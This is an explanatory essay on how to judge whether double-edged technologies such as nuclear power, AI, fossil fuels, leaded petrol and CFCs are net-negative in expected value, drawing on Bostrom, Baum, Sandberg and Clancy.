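# Dual-use technologies and whether nuclear power, AI and fossil fuels are net-negative in expectation

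## What does it mean to call a technology net-negative in expectation?

A technology is net-negative in expectation when, judging by what people know at the time, the expected value of a world with it is lower than that of a world without it. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This calculation is unnecessary for technologies that are clearly useful or clearly harmful, but it matters when the benefits and harms are both large, whether the harms come from misuse, accidents or the side effects of normal use.

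In *Planet in Peril*, the historian Bess (2022) groups fossil fuels, nuclear technology, artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology together because each can bring great benefit and great harm and is hard to control. Coal, oil and gas have powered industry since the early 1800s, and burning them releases soot and carbon dioxide. Nuclear power makes electricity by splitting atoms, which is also how a fission bomb works. AI software does work that used to take human intelligence, and some of its developers fear losing control of it.

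### Dual-use and double-edged

In the narrow sense used in export-control law, a "dual-use" technology has both civilian and military uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) applies the term to goods, software and know-how "which can be used for both civil and military purposes", including anything that could help someone make or deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Exporters need a licence for items listed in the regulation's first annex. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the official summary, gives ten headings from that list, including nuclear materials and facilities, computers, telecommunications, and sensors and lasers. An unlisted item can still need a licence if the authorities tell the exporter that it may be intended for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The law also covers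 information, so emailing a controlled design to someone outside the Union, or describing it to them over the telephone, counts as an export.

Bioethicists apply "dual-use" more broadly, to anything that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, give the example of an Australian experiment on mousepox. The researchers wanted an infectious contraceptive to control plagues of mice, and added a single gene to a mild strain of the virus. The new strain killed even vaccinated mice, which raised the possibility that someone could make smallpox resist vaccination in a similar way. Miller and Selgelid also point out that a harmful use need not be military, and that a military use need not be harmful. A drug company could release a germ in order to sell the cure, while research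 into germ warfare could serve purely to protect people from it.

Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, defines the broad sense more exactly, with three conditions. Someone is deciding whether to pursue a project that will probably create or spread scientific knowledge; people could use that knowledge for morally good and morally bad ends; and the risk of bad use is serious enough to make it unclear whether the project is permissible. His classic case is the nuclear physics of the early and mid-twentieth century, when some physicists doubted whether they should take part in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He says one way to resolve the problem is a "use assessment", in which the person deciding first works out the likely uses and then bases the decision partly on them.

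The legal and ethical senses of dual use have also overlapped. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes how concern over dual use moved in the 2000s from technologies, which customs officers can stop, to research itself. In 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team had engineered a bird-flu virus that spread easily between mammals. Rozell (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, recounts that the Dutch government asked Fouchier to apply for an export licence before he published, under an earlier EU export regulation. He received the licence within days, but the use of a weapons law on a virology paper shocked many scientists.

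Fossil fuels are double-edged but not dual-use in the narrow sense. Armies burn diesel and jet fuel, so the words "civil and military" could cover them, but they could also cover ordinary supplies such as boots and bread. The law works mainly through its list, and none of the ten headings names coal, oil or gas. More fundamentally, even the broad sense fits fossil fuels poorly. Miller and Selgelid describe a dilemma involving the original researcher and a second user who later turns the results to another purpose. At a coal-fired power station, a single user produces both the benefit and the harm. The operator burns coal to make electricity, as everyone intended, and the same fire emits soot and carbon dioxide.

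Economists call a harm like this an externality, which is a harm or benefit to people who have no part in the decision that causes it. The power company and its customers agree on a price without involving the family downwind. An externality can also be good, as when one person's vaccination protects a neighbour. Buyers and sellers of a technology presumably gain from it, but the price leaves out the effects on everyone else, so strong sales are poor evidence that the technology does good overall.

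### Expected value before and after the event

Rozell introduces expected value with a small game. A player has a 50 per cent chance of losing one dollar and a 50 per cent chance of winning two. The expected value is half of minus one dollar plus half of two dollars, or fifty cents. Over many rounds, the average winnings per round come close to fifty cents, though no single round pays that amount.

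Now take a technology with a 99 per cent chance of saving 1 million lives and a 1 per cent chance of killing 200 million. Its expected value, in lives, is

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.01 \times 200{,}000{,}000 = -1{,}010{,}000$$

or about minus 1 million. If the alternative is a world in which neither thing happens, the technology is net-negative in expectation, although it turns out well 99 times in 100. The verdict hangs on a tail risk, a low-probability outcome so bad that it can dominate the expected value. It also hangs on how low the probability is. With a chance of disaster of one in a thousand, the same technology would have an expected value of about plus 800,000 lives; the sign changes at the break-even probability, where expected harm equals expected benefit, which in this example is about one in 200. Bess has a homelier version, a shady deal that pays you a million dollars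 if you win and kills you and your family if you lose. You might take it if the chance of losing were one in a trillion. At one in 20 most people would decline, though the prize and the penalty have not changed.

The worst outcomes in the tail are existential catastrophes, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Bess sorts disasters into five levels: the destruction of a city, the destruction of large parts of a continent, a worldwide return to the Stone Age, human extinction, and the end of all life on the planet. The last two are existential by definition. A return to the Stone Age is existential only if humanity never recovers, and the destruction of a city is not an existential catastrophe.

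Judging a technology in advance means weighing its possible outcomes using what is known at the time, while judging it in hindsight means counting what happened. Someone who looks back on the 99-to-1 technology will almost always find a million people alive and no disaster. She can truthfully say that it did good, but she cannot conclude from this that introducing it was wise. Ten independent gambles of this kind would all succeed about nine times in ten, so even a run of successes is weak evidence that the risk was acceptable. Similarly, a bad outcome does not prove that the decision was unwise.

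The builders of the first atomic bomb had to make such a judgement without a trial run. In 1942, Bess recounts, the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues whether an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air react with one another and set the atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and Emil Konopinski later agreed after working through it in detail. The July 1945 test did not ignite the air, which settled the physical question for a bomb of that size. But whether the scientists were right to run the test depends on how much trust the calculation deserved beforehand.

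An average also hides differences that many people care about. Rozell compares a 10 per cent chance of one death with a 0.01 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths. Both come to 0.1 expected deaths, yet few people would call them morally equivalent. So someone can accept that a technology is net-negative in expectation but deny that this should decide whether to use it. They can also reject a technology they accept is net-positive because they find the risk unacceptable.

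### Four choices behind a verdict

Unlike in the example, where the numbers were given, an analyst assessing a real technology must choose a baseline, a unit to judge, a set of beings whose welfare counts, and a discount rate before calculating its expected value. Rozell classes such choices as value judgements, meaning conclusions on which reasonable people can differ while looking at the same data.

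The counterfactual baseline is the world that would have existed without the technology, including whatever would have replaced it. Suppose that people without the 99-to-1 technology would have adopted a rival that also saves 1 million lives if all goes well, but has a 2 per cent chance of the same disaster. The rival has an expected value of about minus 3 million lives. The original technology therefore loses about 1 million lives in expectation compared with a world with neither technology, but saves about 2 million compared with a world that has the rival. Nobody can observe the baseline, and for old technologies it becomes guesswork. If people had left coal in the ground since 1800, the world's population, cities and wars would all have been different. If several groups were about to make the same invention, the world without one particular inventor may differ only in getting it a few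 years later.

The verdict also depends on what is being judged. The discovery of nuclear fission led to both reactors and bombs, so a judgement on the discovery has to include both. A narrower judgement could cover only the history of civil reactors, or just one more reactor on a given site. A total verdict covers a technology's whole existence, while a marginal verdict covers a little more or less of it now. The two can easily conflict. Antibiotics have saved a great many lives, yet an extra course for a patient with a common cold does him no good and helps resistant bacteria to spread. Conversely, suppose a dam's builders flooded so many villages that it did more harm than good in total. Running its turbines for another year may still be nearly pure gain, since shutting them down would not bring the villages back.

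Rozell warns that the exact boundary of the unit being assessed often matters, because including more remote side effects does not always change the answer by less each time. Unplanned uses of a technology, or its interactions with other technologies, can make up a significant part of the risk, and analysts with limited data and money tend to leave them out.

Whether a technology is net-negative can also depend on whose welfare counts. An analyst may include only people alive today, or future people, or animals as well. Philosophers disagree about how to count future people. Person-affecting views count only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, while impersonal views also count the value of lives that depend on our choice. The two views differ most over extinction. On a person-affecting view, the loss is roughly the deaths of everyone then alive, some 8 billion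 people if it happened now. An impersonal view adds all the lives that would otherwise have followed, perhaps vastly more. Person-affecting views also face what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A large change in how a society gets its energy alters who meets whom and therefore which children are born, so most people alive in 2200 would never have existed under a different policy. A strict person-affecting view therefore has difficulty counting a damaged climate as a harm to them.

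Counting animals can change the result just as much. A technology that makes meat cheaper looks like a clear gain only if the calculation leaves out the harm to chickens. Specialists also disagree about how far ahead it makes sense to calculate. Rozell cites a survey in which physicists and geologists were more likely than anthropologists and philosophers to think that one could reasonably assess the risks of storing nuclear waste long term.

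The benefits of cheap electricity are measured in money and the harm from lung disease in deaths, so adding them requires an exchange rate. The usual one is the value of a statistical life, which is the money people would give up for small cuts in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. For example, if each of 100,000 people would pay 50 dollars to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay 5 million dollars to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life would be 5 million dollars. Critics object that this puts a price on a person's life, and defenders reply that it prices only small reductions in risk. Rozell is not wholly persuaded. Poor people have less money to pay with, so the method can undervalue their lives, and the same person will often demand more to accept a risk than she would pay to avoid it. Units other than money also favour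 some people over others. Counting lives saved treats a child and a pensioner alike, while counting years of life gained favours the child.

The discount rate is the percentage by which an analyst reduces the value of benefits and harms for each year they lie in the future. Rozell mentions 7 per cent (the average return on private investment), 1 per cent (the typical growth of consumption per head) and rates that fall over time as choices one might defend. A loss of 1 million dollars a hundred years from now counts as about 370,000 dollars today at 1 per cent, but about 1,150 dollars at 7 per cent.

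If the 99-to-1 technology saves its million people now and any disaster comes in a hundred years, the expected value without discounting is still about minus 1 million lives. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the expected harm shrinks from 2 million lives to about 740,000, and the technology comes out ahead by about 250,000. Any rate above roughly 0.7 per cent makes the expected value positive. Whether deaths should be discounted this way is open to doubt. A dollar invested today grows, which is a reason to discount dollars, but it is hard to see why a death should matter less because it happens later. Rozell notes that high rates shift burdens onto later generations. In the long-run economics of climate change, the choice of rate is often the deepest source of disagreement.

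## How can technologies be sorted into beneficial, double-edged and mainly harmful?

For most inventions, nobody knows the probabilities needed to calculate an expected value. Several writers have therefore tried the rougher method of grouping technologies by features that are easier to judge, such as how many people it takes to cause harm and whether anyone can undo the harm. The boundaries between groups are unclear, and a technology can change groups as people learn more about it.

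### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Bostrom thinks that most balls so far have been white and that humanity has yet to draw a black one. The inventions that carried Europeans across the oceans could count as black for the peoples Europeans conquered. Bostrom attributes humanity's good record to luck, because people have not been especially careful about what they invent.

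Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which drives both reactors and bombs. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom then imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could close every physics department, but the expelled students would try to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the method anyway. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, pay informers and raid homes. Bostrom calls this the optimistic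 version. In the pessimistic one, society collapses but the knowledge survives, so the danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make glass and electricity.

Bostrom generalises from this story. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns; the world has no reliable way to solve global problems when national security is at stake; and people's motives vary widely, so that many act out of self-interest and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a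 fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, which is a lower threshold than existential catastrophe. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways a technology could make the world vulnerable. In a type-1 vulnerability, such as nuclear weapons that are easy to make, destruction becomes so easy that a few ill-disposed people are enough to cause it. An attack that does more damage can be harder to carry out and still pose this threat. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a germ that kills billions, one success would be a global catastrophe. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attempt mass destruction whatever the penalty,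 which in a world of 8 billion means more than 8,000 people.

In a type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating. Nick Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike", in which the side that attacks first with nuclear weapons suffers fairly little damage in return. This might have been possible during the Cold War if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, and each side's fear of the other striking first could have started a war. In fact, by the mid-1960s both superpowers could hide nuclear missiles in submarines, so neither could hope to disarm the other with a surprise attack.

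A type-2b vulnerability arises when many people each have a reason to do a little damage. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. Nearly everyone has a reason to drive, though no single driver could cause that much warming. He also imagines an action that would devastate civilisation if half the world took it, and suspects that half the world might take it to save less than 1 per cent of their yearly income.

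Finally, in a type-0 vulnerability, well-coordinated people go ahead in good faith and are wrong about the risk. An example is a particle-physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the Earth into "strange matter". Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can contain mistakes. Before the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. The yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Scientists had earlier calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was not in that calculation.

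Bostrom argues that protection against most of these cases would require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. It would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He does not claim that such a system would be good overall, and accepts that it could help a tyranny entrench itself. Critics doubt that the present disorder is dangerous enough to justify a world government, and suggest that states could learn to coordinate better without one.

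### What the urn leaves out

If each draw has the same chance $p$ of producing a black ball, the chance of avoiding one for $n$ draws is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each draw had a one in 1,000 chance of producing a black ball, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 draws and less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 5,000. Disaster therefore looks inevitable if people keep inventing and the risk per draw stays constant. If people became better at choosing and handling inventions, so that the risk halved after every hundred draws, they would have about an 82 per cent chance of never drawing a black ball.

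A related objection is that balls do not have fixed colours, because how dangerous a technology is depends on the institutions around it and the technologies people already have. A lethal engineered virus is a smaller threat to a world that can make a vaccine in a month than to one that needs ten years. Bostrom's own account of the Cold War supports this. Missile submarines made nuclear arsenals less likely to provoke a surprise attack, and a new way of tracking submarines could undo that.

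Bostrom concedes much of this in the same paper. He suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, and tying some together with elastic so that drawing one pulls out others. He also replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors grabbing for gold, glory and citations. More importantly, the formal hypothesis does not need fixed colours. It concerns what would happen under weak policing and weak global governance, so it already includes institutions, and Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close again when someone invents an affordable defence.

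This reply keeps the hypothesis viable but makes the urn less useful for sorting, because nobody can label a technology black or white without also describing the world around it. The hypothesis is also hard to test, since no number of safe years would refute the claim that a devastating capability will arrive "at some point".

### Great downsides and objective evil

Baum (2014) uses a simpler criterion in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*. A technology poses a "great downside dilemma" if success would greatly improve the human condition but failure could end civilisation. He compares the choice to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who is poor and ill, with no money for treatment, might accept.

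One of his examples is stratospheric geoengineering, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight and cool the Earth. The particles last only about five to ten years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the flights, temperatures would rise quickly towards the level they would have reached without the particles, just when people were least able to cope. His other examples include the first atomic bomb test, sending messages to possible aliens, and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is capable across a wide range of subjects. He puts sustainable design (from bicycles to advanced solar power), nuclear fusion and space colonisation on the safe side of the line because he thinks that, although they may cause some harm, they do not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe.

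Baum's criterion identifies a small, important group of technologies but mostly leaves out ordinary harm. A product could kill a million people a year without threatening civilisation, and so pose no great downside dilemma. Whether to use a technology that does pose such a dilemma also depends on what would happen without it. Baum asks whether to launch an AI with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if humanity has a 60 per cent chance of dying out without it.

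In *Objectively evil technology*, the futurist Anders Sandberg responds to a list of ten "horrifying technologies" that included weaponised germs, mind-reading devices and machines that can suffer. He suggests that a technology is objectively evil if it predictably causes a substantial increase in existential risk, or a significant increase in death, suffering or other bad things, in either case "without commensurate benefits".

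Sandberg himself questions the wording. It is unclear whether halving the risk from nuclear and biological weapons would be "commensurate" with doubling the risk from superintelligent AI. "Significantly" is at least as hard to interpret. He cites United Nations figures of 15,000 to 20,000 deaths a year from landmines, compared with about 1.2 million on the roads. Cars therefore kill at least 60 times as many people, yet many would call landmines evil and cars worthwhile, because cars do so much more good.

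Sandberg thinks that requiring the harm to be intentional would excuse designers too easily, though it would distinguish landmines, which are meant to injure, from cars, which are not. Dr Guillotin hoped his machine would reduce suffering, and Richard Gatling said his rapid-fire gun would save lives by making armies smaller. The word "predictably" is a more useful qualifier. Sandberg does not think it immoral to develop a technology whose harms nobody could have foreseen, though he expects developers to think carefully about what might go wrong.

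### Eight criteria

These schemes, together with the distinctions between kinds of dual use, suggest eight questions to ask about a technology.

The first question is what a technology was designed to do. Guillotin and Gatling show that good intentions don't guarantee good results, but intended function still matters because engineers keep improving a device at the job it is for. The second question is whether people can keep the good uses while blocking the bad ones. This would be hard with cheaper uranium enrichment, which would lower the price of nuclear electricity slightly, as Bostrom points out, and remove one of the main obstacles to building a bomb. The third question is whether harm requires misuse or follows from normal use, as the smoke from a coal-fired power station does.

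The largest possible loss is the worst outcome that the evidence leaves open, from a single injury to human extinction. Reversibility depends on whether people can stop using the technology and whether the damage ends when they do. Stopping tends to get harder with time. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a dilemma named after David Collingridge, a British historian of science. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but knows little about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people have built their lives and businesses around it.

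It also matters how few people can cause serious harm, since regulators have an industry to regulate if the danger takes a whole industry to produce. Another factor is the balance between attack and defence, meaning whether protecting against a harm is as quick and cheap as causing it. The last is whether there is a safer substitute, which is another way of getting the same benefit with less harm. If one exists, it belongs in the counterfactual baseline.

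The table applies the eight questions to vaccines, cars, leaded petrol, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) and nerve agents.

| Criterion | Vaccines | Cars | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Nerve agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Prevent disease | Transport | Smoother, more efficient engines | Cooling, sprays, foams | Kill or disable people |
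| Can people separate good and bad uses? | Mostly | Partly | No | Only by capturing the gas | Little good use to keep |
| Does harm need misuse? | No, but side effects are rarely serious | No | No | No | No, since killing is the normal use |
| Largest possible loss | Serious injuries from a faulty batch | Over a million deaths a year | Millions of early deaths and widespread brain damage | Loss of most of the ozone layer | Thousands of deaths in an attack, more in a war |
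| Reversibility | Easy to stop; some injuries last | Slow, since towns depend on roads | Exhaust stops at once; lead in soil and damage to children remain | Production can stop; the gases last for decades | States can destroy stocks but not the knowledge |
| Fewest people who can cause serious harm | One careless manufacturer | One driver, for a crash | A few producers and many drivers | A few producers and many users | A small group with some chemists |
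| Does defence keep up? | Yes, through testing and monitoring | Partly, through seat belts and safer roads | No | Hardly | Partly, if masks and antidotes are at hand |
| Safer substitute | Rarely | Partly, such as trains and buses | Yes, from the start | Not at first, later yes | None needed for peaceful purposes |

In the table, vaccines come out as beneficial, cars as double-edged, and nerve agents as mainly harmful. No single row is enough to classify a technology. The original purpose of the first nerve agent was peaceful, since German chemists discovered it in the 1930s while looking for insecticides, and "harm follows from normal use" is true of all five columns. Cars and leaded petrol are similar in several rows and differ most in the last. A car of the 1960s needed petrol of some kind, but a driver could do without the lead far more easily than without the car.

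### Leaded petrol

In the engines of the early 1920s, some of the fuel tended to explode at the wrong moment. This "knock" wasted power and damaged the engine. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors in Ohio, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped it, which let designers build engines that compressed the fuel harder and got more work out of it. Midgley had demonstrated earlier that year that ethyl alcohol also prevented knock. But alcohol had to make up a tenth or more of the fuel and nobody could patent it, while the lead compound worked at about one part in a thousand and General Motors could patent its use.

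Filling stations began selling leaded petrol in February 1923. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and Midgley spent part of that winter recovering from lead poisoning. In October 1924 the compound killed five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and put more than thirty others in hospital, some hallucinating. New York City and several other places banned the fuel. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 when the US Surgeon General called a conference, at which the physician Alice Hamilton warned of the danger to the public. A government committee then examined about 250 men, mainly drivers and garage workers, over a few months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but noted that slower damage might take years to appear and asked for further research. Sales resumed in 1926, and the lead industry paid for much of that research over the next four decades.

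The independent evidence came late. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans' bodies contained about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth did worse in intelligence tests, though none had shown signs of poisoning. By then American filling stations already sold unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers had begun fitting widely in 1975 to clean up other pollutants. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to cut the remaining lead by about 90 per cent, having calculated that the benefits were worth several times the cost. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

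The sociologist Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each. The United Nations Environment Programme says that ending its use worldwide prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. That figure is extrapolated from better-studied countries, so it gives only a rough indication of scale. Even a tenth as many deaths would be a serious harm to accept for preventing engine knock when another remedy was available. Leaded petrol's main advantages over alcohol blends were a lower price and a patent. It also meets Sandberg's standard of predictable harm, at least from 1924, although nobody at the time could have predicted the scale of the harm.

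### CFCs

Midgley also helped develop CFCs. Refrigerators of the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and a leak could poison a family in their sleep. In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues made a CFC that was neither flammable nor toxic, and in 1930 he demonstrated this to an audience of chemists by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. CFCs made refrigerators safer, and no better substitute was on sale. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans and plastic foams too.

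The gases are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen next. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, and these attack the ozone that shields the ground from that same light. In the simplest version of the cycle,

$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}$$

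$$\mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}$$

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and starts again, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and companies turned to other propellants, pumps and roll-on sticks. Refrigeration was harder to change, and producers argued that the link between CFCs and ozone loss was unproven. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, agreeing at first to halve CFC production by the end of the century. As the evidence grew and chemical firms developed replacements, governments tightened this to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere, with a fund to help poorer countries pay. Some of the replacements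 are powerful greenhouse gases, and a 2016 amendment limits those.

Most estimates of the harm describe what the treaty prevented. The US Environmental Protection Agency expects it to spare Americans born between 1890 and 2100 about 443 million cases of skin cancer, most of them treatable, and 2.3 million deaths. Because CFCs linger in the atmosphere, scientists don't expect ozone over the Antarctic to recover until around 2066. CFCs also trap heat. The climate scientist Paul Young and colleagues estimated in 2021 that continued growth in their use would have added about 2.5 degrees of warming by 2100, partly because stronger ultraviolet light would have damaged plants that absorb carbon dioxide. To make his "worse global warming" scenario seem less remote, Bostrom imagines that industry had needed far more CFCs and that their effect on the climate had been severe but delayed.

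The total verdict on CFCs is less certain than the verdict on leaded petrol. If everyone had stopped using CFCs in 1974, the gases might well have done more good than harm, since they replaced poisonous ones and the ozone loss was still small. The marginal verdict is much clearer, because by the late 1980s each extra tonne did lasting damage for a benefit that other products could increasingly provide. Introducing CFCs was reasonable given what people knew in 1928, and no one could have found the problem by testing a refrigerator. Their successful withdrawal doesn't prove that the world can deal with any technology of this kind, because a handful of companies made most of the CFCs and substitutes arrived within a few years. Bostrom contrasts the treaty with the much poorer record on climate change.

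### Is technology neutral?

Some people refuse to sort technologies this way because they think only the uses of a technology are good or bad. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, notes that this view is more often assumed than defended, and that developers can use it to avoid responsibility for what they make.

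The political theorist Langdon Winner attacked the idea that technology is neutral in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?". His most famous example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which he said the planner Robert Moses had designed to keep out buses, and with them the poor and black people who relied on public transport. Historians have disputed the story. Winner also argued that some technologies call for a particular kind of politics. According to AcaWiki's summary of the essay, nuclear weapons and power stations are so dangerous that they need strict control over the people who work with them and the systems around them, which suggests either an authoritarian society or a willingness to tolerate some authoritarianism. The second possibility is easier to accept, since France and Sweden have remained democracies while running guarded reactors for decades.

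Pitt (2014), in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*, gives one of the few full defences of neutrality. According to Heyndels, Pitt argues that a technology could contain moral values only if someone could identify them by observation, which he thinks nobody can do. Pitt defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. The philosopher Boaz Miller objects that this definition begs the question, because endorsing is something people do and so no object could contain a value.

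Heyndels offers a different answer, which is that a device can carry values through its intended function, and also through harmful functions that nobody intended. Pitt's argument considers a device only as matter, and measuring a thumbscrew's physical properties will not reveal cruelty. But describing something as a thumbscrew requires saying what it is for, and investigators can discover that from its design and history. Heyndels adds that neutrality, in its strong form, is a claim about every possible technology, so a single possible counterexample would refute it. Critics can therefore accept that hammers are neutral, and they do not need Winner's story about the bridges to be true.

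Leaded petrol is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the use of a technology can be good or bad. A driver who filled her tank in 1960 was using the petrol as its makers intended, and she probably meant no harm. If her use was bad, so was every other normal use, because the petrol contained lead.

Even if Pitt is right about values, that doesn't change any verdict on expected value. Guns kill the same number of people and do the same amount of good whether or not they contain values.

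## Does the history of technology create a presumption of benefit?

People often judge a new technology by how earlier technologies turned out rather than by its own features. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* gives the simplest form of this reasoning: technological progress has mostly been good for society, which is evidence that it will continue to be, so more of it is desirable. On this view, we should presume that a new technology is beneficial, and anyone who warns of harm has to supply the evidence.

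### Why the record looks good

In 1800 people lived about 30 years on average, and more than four in ten children died before age five. Life expectancy worldwide is now about 73, and fewer than one child in 25 dies that young. Average income, adjusted for prices, is more than ten times higher. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* points out that industrialisation left people richer and more numerous than ever before.

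Many past alarms also look misplaced. When Edward Jenner promoted vaccination with cowpox, a cartoonist drew patients with cows sprouting from their bodies. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for a three-month halt to the riskier gene-splicing experiments. In 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by gene-spliced bacteria, and no epidemic has come from such work. But the absence of harm is weaker evidence that an alarm was misplaced if people acted on it, and biologists had agreed on safety rules for gene-splicing in 1975. Other alarms were right, including Alice Hamilton's about leaded petrol and Molina and Rowland's about CFCs.

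A good record is more convincing if there is a reason to expect it to continue. The economist Matt Clancy offers three in "When technology goes bad", an article on his site New Things Under the Sun. First, inventing takes work, so people rarely do it unless they can use the result or sell it to others who want it. Second, research at the frontier takes ever larger teams of specialists, and someone with a benign aim can recruit them openly, while someone who wants to hurt people has to work in secret. Third, progress gives the authorities better tools for catching dangerous projects, such as satellites and tests that detect new germs in sewage.

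Richer societies also seem to spend more of their effort on safety. Clancy reports the economist Charles Jones's explanation that as people grow richer, each extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Drugs and medical devices have grown from about 2 per cent of American patents to over 10 per cent. The cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules in the United States rose from almost nothing in 1970 to about 1 trillion dollars in 2018.

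Clancy does not claim that this guarantees a good result. Armies develop weapons in secret with large, willing teams. Customers also buy products that hurt other people, such as leaded petrol. Markets can entrench a harmful technology too. In a 2012 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which Clancy describes, firms do research where the customers are. Fossil fuels already have the most customers, so research makes them cheaper and renewable energy falls further behind. A carbon tax and research subsidies can reverse this, and clean energy eventually no longer needs help, but the longer a government waits, the more it has to spend.

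AI could weaken Clancy's second reason in particular. He imagines a disturbed, moderately wealthy person developing a biological weapon with a language model trained on the whole scientific literature. If software can replace the specialists, their refusal to help no longer protects anyone. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) extends the worry to science in general. He thinks that under present institutions someone is likely to discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple method of mass destruction like Bostrom's "easy nukes". Nielsen suspects that physicists and chemists find the idea more plausible than economists do because they have a better sense of what matter can be made to do.

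Clancy's account therefore supports a stronger presumption of benefit for some technologies than for others. A new refrigerator needs willing buyers and a team of engineers, and it can do only limited damage. These reasons to expect benefit are much weaker for a technology that lets one person do the work of a laboratory.

### People who lived through the change

In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026), the researcher David Manheim accepts that technology has helped people in the long run but argues that the largest changes hurt most of those who lived through them. His title refers to an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society gradually, much as earlier technologies did. Manheim thinks this comparison, if correct, is a reason to worry about the people who live through the change.

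Manheim's main examples are farming and early industry. Farming fed more people, but he says it worsened health and shortened lives for about 10,000 years, while rulers gained larger populations and armies. Industry brought cheap goods along with dangerous factories, pollution and disease, and its bad phase lasted about a century. He takes three more examples from a list by the chatbot ChatGPT: writing, iron, and electricity together with computing. Early writing helped tax collectors long before ordinary people had novels to read. These three examples add little support because, as Manheim admits, he asked the chatbot a leading question about the harms.

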